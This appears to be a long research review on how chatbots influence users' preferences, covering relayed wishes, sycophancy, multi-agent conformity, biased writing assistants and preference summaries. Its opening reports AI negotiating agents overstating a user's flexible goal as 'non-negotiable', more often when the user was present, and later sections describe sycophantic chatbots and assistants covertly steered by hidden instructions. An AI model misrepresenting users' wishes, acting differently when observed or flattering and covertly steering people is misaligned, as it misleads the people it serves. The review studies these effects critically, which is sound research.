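*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) measured one such distortion in AI agents negotiating with another party. The agents presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35 percent of runs that included the user and 2.92 percent of runs that did not. In one run, the user called a goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". The tactic was only weakly related to better deals. A firm line is obviously useful in a negotiation, so a chatbot advising a couple might exaggerate less often.

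A modest exaggeration could still change the user's decision. Suppose the partner would really rate moving 4 and staying 6. The user would then move, by 9 to 8. If the chatbot exaggerates this mild preference to 2 and 8, the user stays.

People can correct an AI's errors about their preferences when they see them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants read an AI's description of their preferences and often toned it down when they corrected it. One said the AI had called them environmentally responsible, but "whether I really am is another matter". A partner who isn't part of the conversation can't make these corrections.

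A chatbot could avoid exaggeration by reporting only which option the partner prefers. The Habermas Machine does something similar by combining rankings instead of ratings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up ratings assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who overstate theirs. The sums in the job example depend on the same assumption. But the partner in that example ranks staying first both before and after the report, so a ranking would leave out how strongly the partner prefers it, which is what reverses the user's choice.

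### What a relay leaves out

A user's partner may have said that they would hate to move this year, or that they would move if they could keep their job. If the chatbot reports only that the partner would hate to move, it leaves out a condition that might have led the couple to a plan they both liked. The user may then stay because of a wish the partner never expressed in that form.

An AI that reports what several people want can also change how much each person's view counts. Tessler and colleagues analysed the text of the Habermas Machine's statements and found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first versions, matching the minority's average share of 29 percent. The weight rose to 0.36 in the versions revised after members sent in criticisms. The extra weight may be welcome because it keeps the majority from drowning out the minority, but readers couldn't tell from a revised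 statement how many people held each view.

Some rewording helps people talk. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had an AI suggest messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. That person could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, so they controlled what the other person read. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither side's policy positions changed.

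Without that control, a softer message could hide how upset someone is. One couple in *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026) worried that a language model might misread their emotions or make their messages feel inauthentic. They still designed an AI messaging assistant for themselves, but wanted it to mediate rather than prescribe solutions.

### Wishes the user cannot check

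The user with the job offer can ask their partner whether the report is right, but families making medical decisions for a patient who has lost the capacity to decide usually can't ask the patient. Although they are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that they often misjudge what the patient would want.

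Some researchers have proposed training a language model on a patient's own digital records, such as messages and posts, to predict their wishes. Marchegiani (2026) argues against this in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the records contain relevant evidence, the family can read it directly, with more of its context. If they don't, the model may produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people tend to want.

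The argument also applies to a chatbot that tells a user what their partner wants. If it has a message in which the partner discusses the move, and permission to share it, it can quote the message. If it has only what the user has typed, its report combines the user's account with generalisations about partners. A user who typed that their partner was "a bit unsure" might then read that the partner would be miserable and take this as new information, when the chatbot had guessed it from the user's own words.

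Such a guess can still be useful. The user may have mentioned, weeks apart, that the partner turned down two trips to the new city and changed the subject whenever the job came up. A chatbot could detect this pattern before the user does, point to those occasions, and suggest that the user ask the partner about them, without claiming to know what the partner wants.

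## Social cues from the chatbot itself

Besides passing on other people's views, such as a partner's wishes, a chatbot can send social cues of its own by praising a plan, agreeing with the user, or taking a warm or gloomy tone. If it calls moving for a job a "brave" choice, the user may lean further towards moving, as they might if a friend had said it, even though they have learned nothing new about the job, the city or their partner.

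### Why a chatbot's approval might count

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that computers have feelings. In one experiment they describe, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did. Those computers showed only plain text. Chatbots hold conversations, so they give people many more reasons to apply the same rules. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment, with only 22 participants, in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human even when they knew it was a machine.

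Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Under informational influence, they treat others' views as evidence, and under normative influence, they want approval or fear disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard used a task devised by Solomon Asch, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Participants went along with the group less often when they answered anonymously, but some still went along. Anonymity removes most of the risk of disapproval, so the remaining agreement looks more like informational influence.

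When a chatbot calls a move brave, the user might favor it more because they think a system trained on so much human writing can tell which moves work out, because they don't want to seem timid, or for both reasons.

Adding more chatbots should affect the two differently. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser is right 70 percent of the time. If three independent advisers agree, the chance that they are right is:

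0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93 percent

If the three advisers are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the chance is still 70 percent. A user who understands this has no reason to treat the extra copies as evidence, but may feel outnumbered anyway.

### One, three or five voices

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 93 people discussed two questions with one, three or five AI agents: whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one question and opposed it on the other. Everyone saw the same scripted arguments, made either by a single agent or by several agents taking turns.

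When the agents disagreed with participants, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view with three agents and 0.16 points away from it with one. The difference of 0.67 points has a margin of error of nearly half a point. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five unanimous opponents threatened people's sense of freedom and made them resist, which psychologists call reactance, but they did not test this explanation.

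When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three (0.58 points versus 0.13). The change with one agent (0.25 points) did not differ significantly from either, so this is poor evidence that a group of agreeing chatbots strengthens opinions more than a single one does.

Participants also rated how much influence they had felt. Informational influence did not differ between the groups, but normative influence did. On the question about cars, it was 3.1 out of 7 with one agent and 3.8 with five. In written answers, one of the 31 people with a single agent mentioned pressure to agree, as did six of the 30 with five agents. One compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". These results are roughly what the calculation about copies predicts, although the questions separated the two kinds of influence only loosely. One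 item meant to measure informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also say yes.

The groups also differed in age, averaging 32 for people with five agents and 38 for those with one. Within the five-agent group, younger participants reported more normative influence, and this trend would explain about a third of the difference on the question about cars. Some of the pressure also came from a separate host agent, which pointed out that the other agents all agreed.

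### Watching another agent give in

A second agent can also join the user as a target of persuasion. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people in Japan for a text conversation in which one agent urged them to eat better. In three of the four conditions, it also urged a second agent, called Yuu. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions it agreed in the third of five turns, and in the other it never did. Some participants had first chatted with Yuu about a habit such as sleep or exercise.

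People's attitudes changed more when Yuu accepted the advice than when it didn't, and they changed most when people had also chatted with it beforehand. The clearest comparison is between the two groups that chatted with Yuu first, because they differed only in whether it accepted the advice.

This could be conformity, but Yuu may also have given reasons for accepting that participants found convincing. A demand effect is also possible, because participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped would follow when Yuu changed its mind. Before the conversation, they had practised judging from written exchanges whether an agent had been persuaded, and had to get at least seven of ten right, so they knew what to look for.

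People don't always conform to machines. Sasaki and Inaba recount that one team repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, while another used a different version and did find it. In a third experiment, children went along with a group of robots, but adults tended to resist.

### What fifteen people can show

Fong's *Influence and Conformity in Group Dynamics* reports a pilot study that asked 15 people to define happiness and then argue about it with GPT-4 for ten minutes. GPT-4 answered as two characters. For one group, both characters always disagreed with the participant. For the other, one always disagreed and the second could take either side.

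The reported percentages imply that one of nine people changed their view in the first group and two of six in the second. The paper says that the independent second character "significantly increased conformity", but later acknowledges that so small a sample cannot establish statistical significance. If three of the 15 were going to change their minds whichever group they were in, chance would put at least two of them in the smaller group about a third of the time. Average confidence in the second group fell from 5.83 to 4.67 out of 7, a total of seven points across six people, so one or two of them could account for most of the drop.

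The participants' comments are more useful than the percentages. One said that having two strong opinions against theirs made their own seem weaker. Another found the second reply repetitive because it was so similar to the first. A third said the second character seemed more understanding, but noticed on rereading that it had expressed much the same view as the first in different words. A larger study could test how common each of these reactions is.

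In their comments, participants also called the chatbot "combative" and "condescending", although Fong had only instructed it to disagree. A larger repeat of the study would need to correct this design flaw by controlling the chatbot's tone, to avoid testing rudeness along with disagreement.

### Agreement and flattery

Chatbots agree with people more often than they join together to oppose them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. A common worry is that sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning, so that someone inclined to take a new job, for example, becomes surer about taking it.

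Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,510 US adults making 30 kinds of decision, most of them with real money at stake. In one, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In others, they divided savings between a safe account and a fund, or said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Each person made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

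The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. To see what this did to decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher answer with people who leaned towards a lower one. Talking to the chatbot lowered the answers of the first group by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of the second by 0.103:

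Change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and about a fifth closer together with one. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the narrowing, because people in the control group had stated a leaning in the same way. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task showed marginal evidence of widening (p = 0.054), which could easily happen by chance among 30 tests. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.

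A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, and 77 percent of the considerations it raised were supportive. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing seen with the first version, but did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

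This is probably because even a sycophantic chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. If 62 percent of its points support taking the job, the other 38 percent do not, and the user may not have thought of those on their own. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the standard chatbot. The two groups also moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing points. Flattery was the weakest predictor among the measures of sycophancy. These results suggest that people were influenced more by information than by a wish for approval, though the comparisons between conversations are correlational.

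Conlon and Schwardmann also propose that users expect a chatbot to be on their side and so discount its support, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others did. If so, a chatbot more sycophantic than people are used to would mislead them, because they wouldn't discount its support enough.

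The narrowing was about as large in tasks that depend on personal preference as in tasks with a correct answer, but it is harder to interpret in the preference tasks. If two people calculate a tax bill and their answers converge, at least one has probably come closer to the truth. But two people who converge on how much to give a stranger may each have considered a point they had missed earlier, or the chatbot may have drawn both towards a conventional amount. People felt more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but they could have felt this confidence in either case.

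### Being told you were right in a quarrel

Research on personal conflicts seems to show the opposite. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After one interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) puts the differences at 25 percent for conviction and 10 percent for willingness to apologise, make amends or change.

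Those percentages compare people who talked to an affirming AI with people who talked to one that didn't affirm them, so some of the difference may come from the second AI making people doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots differed in the same direction, with the more sycophantic one leaving people's decisions 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the standard one did. Only their comparison with no chatbot shows that the standard one left people less attached to their first leaning than they would have been without it.

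The topic could also matter. Someone who asks about a quarrel wants to know whether they behaved badly, so "you did nothing wrong" is welcome in a way that support for an investment is not. They also choose what to tell the chatbot about the other person. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, whereas most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced the financial consequences of their choices.

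The studies differ on whether people want more sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one, by 0.07 points out of 5. Both results make sense if people prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one but don't want much more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, and every one raised more points for the user's leaning than against it.

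### When the chatbot does the moving

A chatbot can also begin by disagreeing and end up on the user's side. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants read a fixed statement, debated a standard chatbot, or debated one that had personal information about them. The researchers recorded the person's and the chatbot's positions before and after.

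People's opinions barely changed. The chatbots' positions moved much more, towards the person's. Personal information increased the movement on both sides. Either party's position was most likely to change after a turn in which participants told a personal story.

This null result deserves as much weight as the positive ones. On average, an opinionated chatbot hardly changed people's minds, even over a whole conversation. The people who faced a single opposing agent in Song and colleagues' experiment didn't move towards it either. This may be partly because many people had probably already thought about such topics, and because views tied to a person's identity or morals are hard to shift. These reasons apply less to people choosing how to split $3 with a stranger.

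Users could have moved in opposite directions even though the average change was close to zero. The chatbot also moved towards the user, which may have removed the pressure that would have changed the user's position. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that keeps its position, as Song and colleagues' scripted agents did, or one that gives way.

A chatbot that first disagrees with users and then agrees could also make them more confident. They may feel that they have persuaded an independent critic, when the chatbot has mostly adapted to what they wrote. Its agreement, like agreement between copies of one model, adds little evidence that the user was right.

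### Advice built around the user's life

Many assistants can now store facts about a user and adjust their tone to suit that user. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested these two kinds of tailoring separately. Their 240 participants, nearly all of whom owned shares, ranked three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were about equally attractive, so no ranking was correct. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again.

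For half the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to something about their life, such as their work, age, household or income, and appealed to their values, for example by saying that they would "rather own something that lasts". Independently, half the participants got a chatbot whose style matched their personality, so an extravert received livelier messages. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

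The researchers measured the distance between a ranking and the chatbot's by adding up how many places each company's position differed. If the chatbot ranks the companies A, B, C and a participant ranks them B, A, C, then A and B are each one place off, so the distance is 2. If the participant then adopts the chatbot's ranking, they have moved 2 places towards it. The largest possible distance with three companies is 4.

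| Outcome | No personal context | Personal context | Style not matched | Style matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35% | 59% | 41% | 53% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, towards the chatbot's view | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 25.8 |
| How far participants noticed that kind of tailoring (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 | 4.72 | 5.23 |

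When the chatbot used personal context, people were more likely to change their ranking and moved closer to the chatbot's. Matching people's style did not bring them closer to the chatbot's ranking, and the apparent effect of style matching on how many people changed their ranking was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither kind of tailoring detectably changed how trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct people thought the chatbot was. People who got personal context said the chatbot had influenced them more, so they were somewhat aware of the effect.

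The test of style matching was weaker, however. Participants' ratings of how much they noticed differed by 2.2 points on the seven-point scale for personal context, but by only half a point for style matching. A more obvious match might have had more effect.

The third row of the table is based on participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company. The researchers subtracted the change in rating for the company the chatbot ranked last from the change for the one it ranked first. Personal context made almost no difference to this figure, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Personal context may have changed the order of companies that people liked about equally, which takes only a slight change in preference. Or people may have used different considerations to rank the companies than to rate them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did when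 they chose between bets and then priced them. Either way, the higher share of changed rankings doesn't mean that participants in the personal-context group wanted the chatbot's top-ranked company much more than other participants did.

It is also debatable whether personal context is a social cue. When a chatbot remembers someone's job, they may feel understood, but they also have a reason to see its argument as relevant. Relevance seems the more likely explanation for the effect, because personal context did not make people like or trust the chatbot more. That would make the effect closer to framing. In the job example, the chatbot might say that "someone who values independence as much as you do" would enjoy the new city, which ties an option to a value and addresses the user personally.

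### Manner and personality

A chatbot's style can also vary without matching the user's. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, with about 45 people talking to each.

The chatbot's overall personality did not affect donation decisions, but people who met a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, felt less attached to the cause, and judged the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. They still tended to donate more. The researchers had predicted that people would donate more after talking with an optimistic chatbot.

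Trust, perceived competence and empathy with the people in need all predicted donations, but the pessimistic chatbots lowered trust without lowering donations. Trust may have predicted donations only because generally trusting people also give more. Pessimism might also have increased donations in another way, such as by making the need seem greater, and so offset the loss of trust. With so few people per personality, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on giving in either direction.

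Users' beliefs about who or what they are talking to may also matter little. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which everyone talked to the same model, but some were told it was a human expert, some a layperson and some ChatGPT. Participants became less certain of false or unsupported beliefs whichever label they were given. However, the experiment concerned facts rather than preferences, and with facts the quality of an argument might matter more than its source.

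### Choices and impressions

What the chatbots said about the decision changed choices most clearly. The balance of supporting and opposing points affected decisions involving real money, and arguments built around people's lives affected how they ranked investments. Extra voices and a companion who gives in changed people's self-reported thoughts or intentions, but adding more voices did not always increase the effect. Personality and matched style have so far changed choices little or not at all.

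A chatbot's manner reliably changes how people see it. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information is badly wrong. In an experiment described in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, people consulted an AI doctor and could ask a second AI for its opinion. Agreement raised people's confidence in the doctor's recommendation, while disagreement made the doctor seem lazier. Both effects appeared only when people saw the doctor as humanlike.

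How much users like or trust a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruijten in which a dominant system persuaded people more but was liked less. A system that matched the user's personality was liked more but was no more persuasive. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a trade-off between getting people to reconsider their opinions and keeping their trust. A company that checks only whether users are satisfied could therefore miss a change in what they choose, and a user who finds a chatbot cold or unconvincing may still rank their options differently after the conversation.

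## When the AI writes or sums up the user's view

Besides offering praise, agreement and extra voices, an AI can influence people by supplying words they treat as their own. Suppose someone is emailing their sister about the job offer. They type "If I stayed here", and the writing assistant suggests "I'd always wonder what I had missed", which they accept. A week later, their sister asks what they want, and they say they would regret staying. They may have felt that all along, or they may have kept the sentence because it sounded right and later taken it as a record of their feelings.

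A chatbot can also put a preference into words by summing up: "So what matters most to you is your independence." If the user says yes, that statement becomes their stated preference, although the chatbot wrote it.

### Learning a view from one's own words

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by noticing what they do. Someone unsure whether they like fish may conclude that they do because they keep ordering it. This process, which Bem called self-perception, should matter most when a person's feelings are weak or unclear, and least when their behaviour has an obvious outside cause, such as a payment.

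Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) found a related effect, "saying is believing". Students read an ambiguous description of a man, then wrote a message describing him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted the message to suit the recipient, and their own impressions later shifted the same way. Students who knew the recipient's opinion but never wrote the message showed no such shift. The parallel with writing assistants is loose, because their users' slant comes from the suggested text instead of a wish to suit the recipient.

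People can adopt a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had picked it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for the choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

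Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI-written answers, and they reported only 9 percent of 200 swaps. One person picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". Some people may have noticed a swap and not bothered to object, and few probably cared much about the answers. But the effect also appears with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's survey answers, and 69 percent of people missed at least one reversal.

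### An opinionated writing assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that an opinionated AI writing assistant can change users' views on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

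Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported its stance. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). The two assisted groups differed only in the assistant's stance, so having an assistant can't by itself explain the gap between them.

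Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30 percent noticed, compared with 10 percent of those who agreed with it. Demand effects seem unlikely to explain the result, since only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

The assistant may have given people arguments they hadn't thought of (informational influence). Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than shifting gradually. That is weak evidence, since one good argument in the first suggestion could have the same effect. A better test would give some people the same arguments without the assistant.

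### Suggestions compared with a list

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran that test in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. Everyone then gave their opinion of the tests on a five-point scale, in a survey that also asked about unrelated subjects.

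People who wrote with the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on the scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

This doesn't prove that people were learning their views from their own words. They read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and continued their sentences. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions, or the suggestions may have interrupted their thinking.

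About 30 percent of people with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Coming to believe text they had accepted can't explain that shift. This result is less certain than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, showing them replays of their sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought, and the writers turned to judging the suggestions instead. Topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted. Someone who rejects a sentence about online bullying might still write their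 own sentence about it, and later take that as a sign of what worries them. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after giving their opinions on the topic. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal began "In my view", and the AI suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who were given suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group didn't.

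Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

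Self-perception could explain why the warnings failed. The warnings gave people a reason to distrust the AI, but people answering the survey may have been drawing on an essay they regarded as their own. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause, and mentioned two other possibilities. People may change their opinion to match what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance), or writing about one side may keep its arguments in mind (accessibility). Accessibility should fade sooner than a conclusion people draw about themselves, but the study measured only short-term effects, so it can't separate accessibility from self-perception.

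### Keeping a sentence to save effort

People may keep a suggestion to save typing, even if they don't believe it. This is a particular concern with paid participants, who have a reason to finish quickly.

Convenience explains some of the slant in the posts by Jakesch and colleagues' participants. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), posts finished in under 160 seconds leaned 0.38 points towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for those that took four to six minutes. But most participants didn't accept text blindly. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant.

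The survey is better evidence of belief than the posts, because it offered no text to accept and agreeing with the AI saved no effort. Opinions still shifted in the survey, by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 in the posts. Some people may have answered in line with their post to seem consistent. The smaller shift suggests that text written with AI can overstate how far someone's opinion has changed.

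In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions before an AI wrote alternatives from their ratings, notes or full text. The participants then had to edit each AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, perhaps partly to save effort. But they also preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, even though choosing it saved them little effort, since their own was already finished. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better.

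Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI versions as more extreme in their views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. The studies measured how readers saw the writers, so they don't show whether the writers' own opinions became more extreme.

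The reasons people give for using AI text may also be unreliable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people often mentioned quality and personalisation, although neither predicted which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that people find it awkward to admit they want to avoid mental effort. On Bem's account, someone who knows they kept a sentence to save time shouldn't treat it as evidence of what they think, but they might if they have forgotten why they kept it. A sentence they accepted out of laziness could therefore affect what they later believe.

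### "So what matters most to you is..."

Chatbots often paraphrase what users tell them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) defines paraphrasing broadly, to include repeating or summarising what someone said and interpreting their feelings. An interpretation can add something the user didn't say. For example, if a user mentions a job's salary twice and their partner once, the chatbot might write that their career comes first, although the user hadn't decided that.

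No published experiment appears to have altered a chatbot's running summary of a user's preferences and then checked whether the user corrected it. Such summaries could plausibly change preferences, but this is untested. The user would have to leave a wrong summary uncorrected, and the summary would have to affect what they later want.

There is good evidence that people let wrong descriptions stand. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran a survey of 1,800 people in which, for one group, a chatbot sorted answers into categories and asked whether it had them right. Depending on the question, people said yes to 92 to 96 percent of the labels, while independent coders agreed with 61 to 91 percent. When people explained their view of the economy, the figures were 96.2 and 66.7 percent. If the coders were right, and everyone with a correct label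 said yes, the share of people with a wrong label who also said yes was:

(96.2 − 66.7) / (100 − 66.7) ≈ 89 percent

The true figure may be lower, because people know what they meant and the coders had to infer it, but a user's "yes" is still weak evidence that a summary is accurate.

People sometimes object to how a chatbot describes their views. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a chatbot infer the values of 20 people from a month of conversation and then explain those values to them. Participants objected when it read too much into what they had happened to say or missed cultural nuance, but 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. They may have been convinced partly because people are easily impressed by descriptions of themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found made-up predictions about their behaviour convincing,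 whether these supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test.

### Acting on a false description

The closest AI experiments tested whether a false description of people's values changes their choices. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people what they supposedly cared about when deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. The statements were random, but the researchers attributed them to an AI model. In the first study, 91 people made ten decisions, read a statement and made the same ten decisions again. The statement had no detectable effect on their choices.

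In the second study, with 322 people, the statement came before any decisions. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependants chose the patient with more years to live 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent in a control group (p = 0.056). The statement that they cared more about dependants had no clear effect. In a third study, the share choosing the patient with more years to live rose from 40 to only 45 percent when the life-expectancy statement came from "AI", but to 60 percent when it came from "expert psychologists". The evidence that an AI's description can change choices is therefore weak.

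Some people rejected the description when asked whether they agreed with it. Of the 67 who read that they cared more about dependants, 21 disagreed. Those 21 then favoured life expectancy in 81 percent of their choices, compared with 34 percent among those who agreed. Many people seem to have known their priorities well enough to judge the description, although agreeing or disagreeing may also have influenced their choices.

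The strongest evidence comes from a study without AI, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). Before Sweden's 2010 election, an experimenter asked voters which side they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policies. For 113 voters, the experimenter secretly covered the answers with a sheet favouring the other side, asked them to explain some of the altered answers and added up the result with them. These voters corrected 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed. For 92 percent of the voters, the total still contradicted their original position, and all of those voters accepted it as their own.

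Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale. The 47 people who discussed their real answers moved 1.7 points towards their true total. The abstract's figure of 48 percent willing to consider switching sides includes 12 percent who were undecided throughout. Ten percent crossed from one side to the other, and 19 percent became undecided. People also argued for the altered answers before they saw the total, so the summary alone may have had less effect.

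Later studies disagree. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't detect the alteration, so they may have registered at some level that something was wrong. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least briefly, and attributes this to self-perception.

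A chatbot's summary may affect people differently from these tricks. Users can scroll up to see what they wrote, and they expect a paraphrase to be approximate, but a slightly wrong summary is harder to spot than a reversed answer. Researchers could test the effect of a wrong summary by asking people to discuss a real decision, then randomly giving them either an accurate summary or one with their two main priorities swapped. They would record who corrected it, then ask everyone to rank their priorities again the next day without seeing the conversation. The comparison group would need an accurate summary rather than none, because reading an accurate account of one's view might strengthen it.

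## How this differs from explicit persuasion

A chatbot can change what someone says they want without anybody intending it, as when it sums up their priorities wrongly and they don't correct it. Explicit persuasion is an open, deliberate attempt to move someone to a stated position by argument or appeal, as when a chatbot says it will make the case for taking a job and then does so. Covert persuasion also aims at a set position, but without the user knowing.

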